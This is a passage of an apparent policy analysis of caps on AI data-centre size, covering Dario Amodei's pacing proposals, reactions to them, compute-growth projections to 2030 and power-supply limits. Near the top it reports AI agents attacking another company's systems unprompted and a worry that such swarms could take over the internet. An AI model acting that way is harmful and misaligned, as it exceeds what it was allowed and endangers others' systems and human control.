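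Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the AI industry's best-known advocate of slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called on companies to improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

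He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, while the United States keeps its export controls on chips.

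In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law that would make the evaluators compulsory and let the government block the training or release of unacceptably risky models. Companies would also have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

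None of these measures limits the size of a site. Amodei does want to limit hardware in China, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three chip-control bills that he supports. An equal cap for both countries would fit badly with that policy, because it would stop the largest American sites from growing while Chinese sites caught up.

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that companies could do so safely. In September he wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense back then", because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on current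 models could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Davidson's argument for a late pause, except that Amodei thinks the right time is now and wants to slow development without stopping it.

These are reasons not to halt training, which a cap of 2,000 MW wouldn't do.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in large sites. It uses Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which would have to shrink under a cap of 1,000 MW. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to adopt audits that Anthropic already has. Karpf's criticism isn't about sites, and there is no evidence that New Carlisle influenced Amodei's proposals, but the limits Amodei chose would let Anthropic keep using the whole campus.

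Others think Amodei's measures are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares them to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. The AI Futures Project estimates, in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait after every new model would delay it by about two weeks. It estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime.

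The estimate for pretraining counts against a facility cap, because a cap would mainly slow large training runs. But a cap would affect every such run, while Anthropic has delayed only one, so a cap should have a larger effect than that delay.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible. But the AI Futures Project also favours limiting the share of computing that companies use for AI research, which would leave them free to build sites of any size.

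### Building as fast as possible

The US administration objects to the idea of slowing down. Two days after Amodei's September essay, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". He also wrote of a conspiracy against AI and data centres and said that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he calls data centres the "Golden Goose" and says communities that resist them will end up "backwards and poor" while others gain jobs and investment. On the competition with China, he said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

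Vice President JD Vance has called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" for rules that would serve their own interests. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the end of September he praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. The industry accord is a one-page voluntary document signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and leaves open the possibility of future laws. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

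The administration has still been willing to restrict particular models. It temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump cited his government's dealings with the company as evidence that the government could handle the risks. An administration that acts against individual models when it sees a threat has less need for a general limit on site size.

The argument about China is strongest against a limit that the United States adopts alone, since an international cap would bind both countries. An international cap would still affect American companies first, because the five known campuses above 500 MW are all in the United States. A cap in megawatts would at least let those companies keep the advantage of their more efficient chips. Any international cap would require talks, and Trump seemed unwilling to hold them in October, when he rejected calls to work with China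 on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The economic argument applies more clearly to a limit on total capacity than to a facility cap. Under a cap of 2,000 MW, companies could build the same total capacity at more sites, and much of the investment and construction would still take place. They would lose some savings from concentrating chips in one place and any benefits of larger training runs. They would also need more communities to accept a campus. Roytburg cites a poll in which 61% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, opposed a new data centre in their community. A facility cap could make that opposition worse by spreading construction across more towns.

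Vance's suspicion also applies less to a cap on site size. Safety rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors who can't afford lawyers and safety teams, but only the largest builders would reach the cap.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the risks of AI overblown, and said at the signing of the accord that "Trust and innovation are not in conflict." Nvidia sells most of its products to data-centre builders. Its shares fell more than 3% on the Monday after Amodei's September essay, as investors considered whether slower model development would reduce spending on infrastructure. Anthropic's shares, however, rose about 8% in early trading when it announced its waiting period and training delay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. A day's trading is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that chipmakers have more to fear from a long slowdown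 than model developers do from a short one.

### Strengthening society's defences first

A third view is that governments should spend less effort on holding AI back and more on preparing for it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think people and organisations will change much more slowly than the technology, which will limit how fast it has effects. AI might speed up drug discovery, for instance, but new medicines would still need years of clinical trials. They recommend reforming the institutions that cause such delays and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

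Kapoor and colleagues criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics for assuming that AI capabilities alone will decide what happens. They accept that slowing the pace of change can buy valuable time. But they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society will need defences against misuse whatever the leading companies do. If they are right, a cap on site size might delay a dangerous capability, but delaying the defences would do more harm than delaying the cap.

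Whether this is enough depends on how fast AI can automate its own development. If it does so within a year or two, dangerous models could arrive long before institutions have changed. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously but see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Both findings could be right, since writing more code isn't the same as doing good research. A cap is also compatible with resilience, although the two would compete for politicians' attention.

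### How well size indicates danger

All these positions are consistent with the view that a site's size is a poor indicator of how dangerous it is. One reason is that the same chips can train a new model or serve users, as most of those in Amazon's Project Rainier did in 2025.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that normally uses 66% of its computing for research to make AI more capable. Under the paper's proposed limits, it would use 20% for that research and 51% to serve customers. Its research computing would fall by more than two-thirds without the removal of any chips. By contrast, if a facility cap reduced the company's computing by a fifth, the company could take the whole cut from the computing that serves customers and leave its research untouched, though it would lose revenue.

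A site below the cap can also do dangerous work. If a 500 MW cap forced SpaceXAI to shrink Colossus 2 to 40% of its current size, the campus would need about 28 minutes, instead of 11, to exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Such a cap would be almost useless to anyone who thinks that limit is the right one.

The cap would make more difference to the largest training runs. A run that takes three months on the whole of Colossus 2 would take about seven and a half months on the smaller campus, unless SpaceXAI also used other sites. Size is therefore a reasonable proxy for danger if the danger comes mainly from very large runs in one place, but a poor one if it comes from many smaller experiments, better training methods or the behaviour of models already in use. Amodei's two main worries, AI that speeds up AI research and agents that attack other companies' systems, come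 at least partly from those other sources.

An owner can change what a site does far more quickly than its size, which weakens this objection. The same chips can serve users one month and train a model the next. Anthropic writes that AI is heading towards designing its own successors "given enough compute". A limit on capacity restricts what an owner could do with a site, even after a change of plan that nobody outside the company knows about.

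### Why outsiders can check size more easily

Supporters of a cap can also reply that a limit on use is only as effective as the inspections that enforce it. Epoch AI's analysts can estimate a site's power without the owner's help, but satellite images can't show whether a company is using its newest model to build the next one.

To check that, Dean and Larsen would have each company log all its computing work, including how long each job ran, who ran it, and which model and data it used. Auditors would then sort the jobs into research that makes AI more capable and everything else. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. That would be far more precise than a satellite estimate of size, but auditors would need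 access to some of a company's most sensitive records.

Evaluators working inside the companies could help if they were independent, but Karpf doubts they would be. If Anthropic paid them, they would depend on the company they were meant to check, and if they earned much less than its staff, many would eventually apply to work there. He adds that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to accept them. Amodei's November proposal would give AI evaluators similar legal backing but leave open who pays them. An American law also couldn't put evaluators inside a Chinese company, and Amodei acknowledges that verification would be a challenge in any agreement with authoritarian governments.

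Limits on use are therefore easier to adopt within one country, while a limit on size is easier to check across a border. But being easy to check doesn't make a size limit useful, and a government could use the same satellite images to decide which sites to inspect without capping any of them. It could also combine the two approaches by letting a site exceed the cap only if its owner accepted audits of how the chips were used. Amazon could then keep a very large campus for serving customers, as long as inspectors could confirm that use.

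## How large the biggest site is projected to be by 2030

Advocates of an early facility cap expect the largest site to keep growing fast, and the case for waiting is much stronger if it doesn't. Forecasts based on past growth and forecasts based on campuses already under construction are similar until about the end of 2027, then diverge widely. If the past trend continues, the largest site in January 2030 will have about 11 times the computing capacity of any site now being built.

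### The record since August 2024

Epoch AI tracks the record by computing capacity, starting with the launch of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 in August 2024. For each date since then, its analysts picked out the site with the most H100-equivalents and took the logarithm of that site's capacity. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so they fitted one to the past records. The slope corresponds to growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. With the starting value read off their chart, the line is:

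record capacity in H100-equivalents ≈ 93,000 × 3.3^t

where t is the number of years since 11 August 2024.

| Date | Record site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 | 93,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 | 170,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 | 260,000 |
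| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 | 380,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 | 590,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 | 630,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 | 790,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 | 830,000 |
| December 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,500,000 |

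Epoch AI published the fit in June 2026, so the last row tests its prediction, which was almost exactly right. Five companies have held the record in a little over two years, so trouble at any one of them hasn't stopped the record from rising.

The growth rate is less certain than the close fit suggests, because there are only about ten past records and each is an estimate. Epoch AI thinks its estimate of a record site's capacity is within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time, and its estimate of the opening date within three months. To test the effect of these errors, the analysts ran 1,000 simulations, each time randomly altering the capacities and dates, picking out the record holders again and fitting a new line. Growth ranged from 2.3 times a year at the 5th percentile to 5.1 times at the 95th. The analysts call this range illustrative, and it covers errors in measuring past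 growth but not the possibility that growth will change.

The list could also be missing a site, most likely outside the United States. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a 1 GW site using only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. If the full gigawatt were IT power, the site would be close to the power record. But with the same computing per megawatt as Huawei's Horinger campus, it would have only about 480,000 H100-equivalents, a third of Colossus 2's capacity. An unnoticed Chinese site is therefore more likely to hold the record for power than for computing.

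Analysts can also disagree about what counts as one site. At the start of 2026, *Data Centers 2026* (datacenterrichness, 2026) compared Epoch AI's data with a ranking by the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis put two groups of Google campuses, around Omaha and Columbus, at the top because it counts campuses linked for training as one machine. New Carlisle came only fourth. A treaty that defined sites this way would start with a different list of the largest ones.

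### Campuses under construction

In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents that summer, and no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. It expected a campus that the developer QTS is building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 3.5 million in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to reach 3.7 million in January 2028.

SpaceXAI kept adding chips to Colossus 2, so the pause didn't happen. By August, Epoch AI was projecting that the site would reach 1.82 million H100-equivalents by February 2027, when its third building should be complete. By early December, the site had completed more than half of the increase from its summer level to that projection.

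The table compares the largest projected capacities for sites under construction with the trend line's value for the same date. The Cedar Rapids figure and the first Hyperion figure are from June, and the others are more recent.

| Site | Projected date | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents (millions) | Trend line (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2027 | 1,531 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | not given | 3.5 | 4.5 |
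| Hyperion, partly built | January 2028 | not given | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Second quarter of 2028 | 2,263 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Stargate New Mexico | December 2028 | 1,750 | 5.1 | 18 |
| Hyperion | Last quarter of 2029 | 2,064 | 5.2 | 50 |

Epoch AI described the jump around the start of 2028 as a return to the trend, but 3.7 million would be near the bottom of the fit's 90% prediction interval for that date, roughly 3.6 to 7.6 million. Epoch AI also reviewed every known site that might become the largest and concluded that growth was unlikely to exceed the trend through 2028.

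The assumed completion date makes a large difference here. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* cites a stormwater permit that gives the end of 2027 for that part of the work, but adds a year to be cautious because satellite images from June 2026 showed no finished roofs. If OpenAI's partners met the permit's date, the campus would have 5.1 million H100-equivalents when the trend line reached 5.2 million.

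Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, would be the largest site by power. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects that it will reach 2,263 MW in 2028, up from 369 MW in July 2026. The planned size of Meta's Hyperion has grown recently. Epoch AI listed it at 1,632 MW for 2028 in early November, and three weeks later Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projected 2,064 MW for the end of 2029, at a capital cost of $78.2 billion.

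If no sites were built beyond those Epoch AI already lists, the record for the largest site would grow only 1.8-fold in power and 3.6-fold in computing between December 2026 and the end of 2029. This underestimates growth, because Epoch AI lists a site only once construction has started, and the fastest builders can turn empty land into a working site in less than two years. SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2, the present record holder, in February 2025 and had 946 MW running 16 months later. A list made by the same rule in January 2025 would have left it out.

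Multi-gigawatt campuses have been slower to build, though. Hyperion, which started in December 2024, will take about five years to reach 2,064 MW, and New Mexico will take a little over three years to reach 1,750 MW. A site that large in January 2030 is probably already under construction or will start in 2027.

### Announced campuses of five or six gigawatts

Companies have announced much larger sites than any they are building. *Hyperion (data center)* says the Hyperion campus could eventually reach 5 GW, more than twice what Epoch AI projects for 2029. An older Epoch AI dataset includes a 5 GW campus in the United Arab Emirates and a South Korean project of up to 3 GW planned for 2028. Builders had broken ground on only the first gigawatt of the UAE campus. The South Korean project would be first on Epoch AI's November list of planned sites if it qualified, but it isn't in the top five.

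The largest recent proposal is SpaceX's Colossus 3 in Cochise County, Arizona. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that the company has requested up to 6 GW. The county's planning commission is due to vote on 9 December, but Arizona's attorney general has asked it to wait. State environmental, water and geological agencies must also review the application, and the electricity agreements need separate approval. The local power cooperative can't yet supply 6 GW, so the campus might depend on gas turbines at first.

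The Arizona site's reported cost of $50 billion is another reason to doubt that it will reach 6 GW soon. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to cost $58 billion with a quarter of that power. The $50 billion either leaves out most of the chips or covers only an early phase.

It is also often unclear whether an announced total covers only IT power or everything the campus could draw. If the 6 GW covers everything, an overhead factor of 1.2 to 1.4 would leave 4.3 to 5 GW of IT power. Plans can also shrink. By November 2025 the developer Crusoe had cut its Goodnight campus in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four, according to Epoch AI.

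### Extending the trend to 2030

The trend line reaches about 58 million H100-equivalents on 1 January 2030. At Colossus 2's present ratio of about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a site that size would need 49 GW of IT power. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined 15.7 GW.

But chips will improve, so the present ratio overstates the power needed. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. By January 2030 that would multiply computing per megawatt by about 2.8, and the same 58 million would need 17 GW. The separate trend in power gives a similar figure. If the record keeps doubling every ten months, it will rise from Colossus 2's 1,246 MW to about 16 GW by then. The two results are close because 2.3-fold annual growth in power and 1.4-fold annual growth in efficiency multiply to about 3.2-fold annual growth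 in computing.

Even 16 or 17 GW would be more than all 99 sites have today. A site with 58 million H100-equivalents would cost about $750 billion at New Mexico's projected cost per H100-equivalent.

The next table starts from Colossus 2's capacity in December 2026 and applies several growth rates.

| Growth in computing per year | H100-equivalents in January 2030 | IT power at the present ratio | IT power if efficiency improves 40% a year |
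|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times (low end of the simulations) | 19 million | 16 GW | 6 GW |
| 2.5 times (longer history of AI supercomputers) | 25 million | 21 GW | 7 GW |
| 3.3 times (Epoch AI's fit) | 58 million | 49 GW | 17 GW |
| 5.1 times (high end of the simulations) | 220 million | 185 GW | 66 GW |

The projection also depends on its starting point. A line that began at 93,000 in August 2024 and grew by a factor of 2.3 a year would reach only about 8 million in 2030, which would need 7 GW at the present ratio or 2.5 GW with better chips. But that line would put today's record at about 640,000, less than half of what Colossus 2 has. The 2030 figure could still be as low as 8 million only if growth slows sharply from now on.

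These figures differ by a factor of 11 even when they all start from the same site, and past records don't show which growth rate will hold. The fit covers less than two years of data. Epoch AI ended its extrapolation in April 2028 so that it would cover no more time than the data behind it, and extending it to 2030 roughly doubles its length. The fit also starts with the first big data centres of the AI boom, when companies could grow quickly from a small base. Whether they can keep multiplying a site's size depends on supplies of power, chips and money, which a line through past records can't measure.

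### How earlier forecasts have done

Several older forecasts for 2030 look similar but describe different things. In particular, forecasting a training run's power is different from forecasting the largest campus's size.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the highest forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the largest training cluster to have about 1 million H100-equivalents and use 1 GW in 2026, rising to 10 million and 10 GW in 2028, and 100 million and 100 GW in 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that a single campus of 1 to 5 GW would be feasible by 2030. RAND's *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025) projected that one training run could need 1 GW in a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030.

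Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of AI supercomputers, summarised by Human Progress, found that computing performance had grown 2.5-fold each year, while power use and cost had doubled each year. If those trends continued, the largest system in 2030 would need 9 GW and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In a white paper from Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI, You and Owen (2025) estimated that the largest training run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW.

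| Forecast | What it covers | Power in 2030 | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | One training cluster | 100 GW | Right about the size of the largest site in 2026; far above construction plans for 2028 |
| Epoch AI (2024) | One campus | 1–5 GW | Colossus 2 has passed the low end |
| RAND | One training run in one place | 8 GW | A site large enough for the 2028 run exists two years early |
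| Epoch AI (2025) | One AI supercomputer | 9 GW | Too low so far |
| You and Owen | One training run | 4–16 GW | Too early to judge |

Aschenbrenner's forecasts of the largest site's size have been the most accurate so far. But for 2028 he projects a site with twice the computing capacity and more than four times the IT power of any site now due by the end of that year. His power figure is too high partly because he assumes one kilowatt per H100-equivalent in every year, although chips are becoming more efficient.

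The supercomputer forecast has been too low. A doubling each year to 9 GW in mid-2030 implies less than 0.6 GW in mid-2026, when Colossus 2 already had 946 MW of IT power. RAND's forecast can't be checked in the same way, because a site that could host a 1 GW training run hasn't necessarily hosted one.

Forecast dates for particular campuses have usually been too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW of facility power in Wisconsin by late 2027. The latest projection is 2,263 MW of IT power by the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW of facility power with Epoch AI's usual overhead for a large cloud company. Projected computing capacity fell less, from about 5 million H100-equivalents to 4.5 million. In its explainer, Epoch AI expected the largest training run at that time to need only about 2.5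 million, half of the campus's capacity.

The first part of the Wisconsin site also shows how uncertain opening dates are. Epoch AI dated it to April 2026, while WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported in late June that Microsoft had finished the building.

The projections from June 2026 have had mixed results:

- Abilene reached a million H100-equivalents in November, as expected.
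- New Carlisle reached about 820,000 in October instead of June.
- Prometheus should have had a million by October but has 770,000.
- Cedar Rapids should have had 990,000 by mid-November, but it isn't among the five largest sites, so it must have less than 769,000.

Yet the largest site's size is still on the trend line, because Colossus 2 grew faster than expected while other sites fell behind. The largest site is whichever project goes best, so delays at most campuses don't necessarily slow growth in the maximum size. This is a reason to expect somewhat more growth than current construction schedules imply.

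### A range for January 2030

A reasonable range for the largest site on 1 January 2030 is 2 to 8 GW of IT power, with a best guess of about 4 GW. That much power would run roughly 5 to 25 million H100-equivalents, with a best guess of 12 million. The range is a judgement based on the evidence above, not a statistical interval.

The low end assumes only that one of the two largest campuses under construction, Fairwater Wisconsin or Hyperion, is roughly on schedule and that nobody builds anything larger. The best guess assumes that Microsoft or a competitor has a site with about 2.26 GW in mid-2028 and then adds power as fast as SpaceXAI recently has at Colossus 2, about 1 GW every 11 months. That would bring the site to 4 GW by January 2030. It would be harder for a new campus to reach 4 GW by then. If SpaceX broke ground on Colossus 3 in early 2027, switched on the first chips eight months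 later and then built at the same pace, the campus would have about 2.4 GW by January 2030.

To reach 8 GW, a company would have to build far faster than that and exceed every total announced so far. This is possible, since Colossus 2 was a surprise and extending the longer-run trend in AI supercomputers gives about 7 GW. Extending the current trend gives 16 or 17 GW, which seems unlikely because someone would have to finish a campus seven times the size of Fairwater Wisconsin within three years, and nobody has proposed one.

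The best guess implies that growth will slow considerably, with power doubling about every 22 months instead of every ten, and computing capacity about every 12 months instead of every seven. If a site has 5 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028, the faster growth will have lasted longer than the construction schedules suggest, and the best guess should rise. If no campus planned for more than 4 GW is well under construction by then, the upper half of the range will be very hard to reach.

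## Whether power supply will slow the largest sites

A site with 4 GW of IT power, the best guess for January 2030, would need about 5 to 5.6 GW of electricity at full load, more than any American nuclear plant produces. Its owner could draw that from the public grid, generate it on or near the campus, or start on gas and join the grid later. The table gives rough times for the first gigawatt. The figures for small turbines come from SpaceXAI's two Memphis campuses.

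| Route | First power | About 1 GW | Step that sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, with room on nearby lines | 1–4 years | 2–4 years | Substations and transformers |
| Grid, with new lines or power plants | 3–7 years | 5–10 years | Building the lines and plants |
| On-site gas, small or rented turbines | 3–8 months | About 16 months | Finding turbines |
| On-site gas, large turbines ordered now | 4–5 years | 5–6 years | A place in the factory schedule |
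| Gas first, grid later | 3–8 months | 16 months or more | Turbines at first, then the grid connection |

### A gigawatt from the grid

A developer who wants a grid connection first asks the utility or grid operator to study how the new load would affect nearby lines and power plants. If the lines have room, the developer mainly needs a substation. Its large transformers typically take two to four years to arrive, unless the utility ordered them in advance. If the lines are full, the utility has to build new ones, which can take five to ten years because it needs to obtain land rights and permits.

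Amazon's campus in New Carlisle shows how quickly a site can grow on grid power when the developer starts early. Amazon announced the project in April 2024 and had the world's largest AI site there by June 2025, powered by the local utility, Indiana Michigan Power. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the campus grew from 398 to 1,037 MW of IT power. That was a bit over half as fast as Colossus 2, which generates its own electricity and added about 1,000 MW in 11 months. Power may not have been what limited New Carlisle's growth, since Amazon also had to finish the buildings and install the chips.

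A newcomer would struggle to repeat this. New Carlisle is in the region served by PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW of the growth. The lobby group Power for Tomorrow notes that PJM's last auction for future generating capacity fell 6.6 GW short of what the region needs. One utility in the region, AES Ohio, forecasts 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its present peak. A single campus with 5 GW of IT power would add about as much load.

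Meta is using a slower way to get grid power for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, one that relies on new plants. The utility Entergy is building three gas plants to supply the campus, with a combined capacity of about 2.3 GW, and expects to finish them in 2028 and 2029. That fits Epoch AI's projection that Hyperion won't pass 2 GW until the end of 2029.

### Federal and Texas rules

By mid-2026, according to ERCOT (2026), which operates most of the Texas grid, large users had asked to connect more than 438 GW of load. That is five times the highest demand the grid has ever served. Nearly 90% of the requests came from data centres, and most of the projects will never be built. ERCOT used to study the requests one at a time, but each big new project could force it to redo the studies for projects further along.

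ERCOT now studies all eligible sites above 75 MW in groups. Developers in the first group, Batch Zero, had to submit their documents by July 2026. In spring 2027 ERCOT will tell each developer how much power the grid can reliably supply, which may be less than the developer asked for. Developers must then post financial security and show that they control the land, and ERCOT will publish the final transmission plan in autumn 2027. Walton (2026) reported in *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* that CenterPoint, the utility for the Houston area, expects about 14 GW of projects in its territory to qualify for Batch Zero.

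A project outside Batch Zero can't apply for the next batch until summer 2027. If the study for that batch also takes about 15 months, the developer will get a transmission plan in late 2028, and the utility won't start on any new lines until then. A new multi-gigawatt campus in Texas that relied on the grid alone would therefore probably not get its power by 2030.

The rules allow owners to get around the wait in two ways. Owners who generate their own power need less transmission capacity, so they can connect a larger site more easily. Owners who let ERCOT cut their consumption when nearby lines are overloaded can connect before all the upgrades are finished. Both options favour campuses that mix gas and grid power.

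Texas officials have both restricted data-centre connections and softened proposed rules for them. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-centre request to connect to the grid, and paused new connections during the audit. Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, reported that projects could lose access to the grid if they failed to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community. In September the state's utility commission adopted weaker connection standards than it had proposed in March. According to DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, it dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers longer to switch their sites on.

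Another Texas rule requires data centres to stay connected through brief grid disturbances. An industry representative quoted in E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* put the cost at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. Colossus 2 cost about $38 million per megawatt of IT power, so even the higher figure would add less than 3%.

The United States has no single national rule for large loads. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, told six regional grid operators that their rules for these loads appeared unjust and unreasonable. Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues (2026) expect the resulting reforms to differ by region, in *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework for Large Loads and Co-Located Generation*. The operators had 60 days to defend their rules or propose changes, but NASUCA's *FERC ANOPR Interconnecting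 Large Load* (2026) notes that they could ask for up to 90 more. The operator for much of the Midwest planned to answer on 17 November if it got the extra time, according to OMS's *FERC Show Cause Order to MISO* (2026).

FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) is meant to leave existing commercial agreements unchanged, so companies that already have a power contract keep their head start. The order also suggests treating a new customer as a large load if its peak demand at a single site is at least 50 MW, even if the site has several grid connections. Treaty negotiators would need a similar definition, and any grid-connected campus near a facility cap would already be in the records of large loads.

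### How Colossus 2 got its power

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, began clearing land beside an existing building in Memphis in February 2025. The local utility was studying whether it could supply between 260 MW and 1.1 GW, but the company hadn't made a final request. In May 2026 the site still had no utility power. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile from a firm that tracks energy projects, adds that the site's gas line was a small domestic one.

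Residents and officials in Memphis were already fighting the turbines at Colossus 1, and SpaceXAI put the generators for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi. In July 2025 it bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, six miles from Colossus 2. Regulators there let it run turbines for a year without a permit, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Medium-voltage lines carry the power across the border to the chips, and batteries at the data centre help manage it.

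| Date | Turbines at Southaven | IT power at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 7 large units running, about 245 MW | Cooling in place for 200 MW |
| October 2025 | Connected to the site | 239 MW |
| Late 2025 | 27 units, 495 MW | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | 46 units, by the state's count | 490 MW |
| May–June 2026 | 59 units, about 1,300 MW | 946 MW |

The first chips were running less than eight months after work began on the land, and about three months after SpaceXAI bought the power plant. The company installed another 19 turbines, with about 500 MW of capacity, between March and May 2026, a shorter period than a grid operator would need just to study a request for that much power.

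All of these turbines are temporary. Mississippi's environmental regulator exempts them from permits for up to a year because they sit on trailers. The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that they count as stationary under federal law because they can't move under their own power. In March 2026 the regulator approved 41 permanent generators totalling about 1.2 GW, but SpaceXAI had installed none of them by mid-May. The law center appealed that permit in April. It also joined the civil rights group NAACP and the environmental group Earthjustice in a lawsuit over the temporary turbines. The groups thought there were 33 turbines when they sued. The regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images taken in May.

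The NAACP then asked a court to shut the turbines down immediately. SpaceXAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. A month later the site was still running, and Epoch AI put it at 946 MW. But the dispute shows that a campus powered by its own turbines can depend on a single air permit, unlike a grid-fed site.

Stricter enforcement would have delayed the site's first chips by at least five months. If SpaceXAI had waited for the permanent permit before running any turbines, the chips would have started in March 2026 at the earliest instead of October 2025. The delay might have been much longer, because the permanent generators still had to be delivered and installed.

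Colossus 1 started on gas power and added grid power later. Mobile generators arrived in June 2024, and the first chips were running by September. Aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at the peak. The company removed most of them as two substations came into service, and by May 2026 the campus had about 300 MW of grid power and 12 turbines with 198 MW. This is probably the best arrangement for owners who can get both, because gas lets them start before the grid connection is ready, and they can then move the turbines to the next site.

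### The queue for turbines

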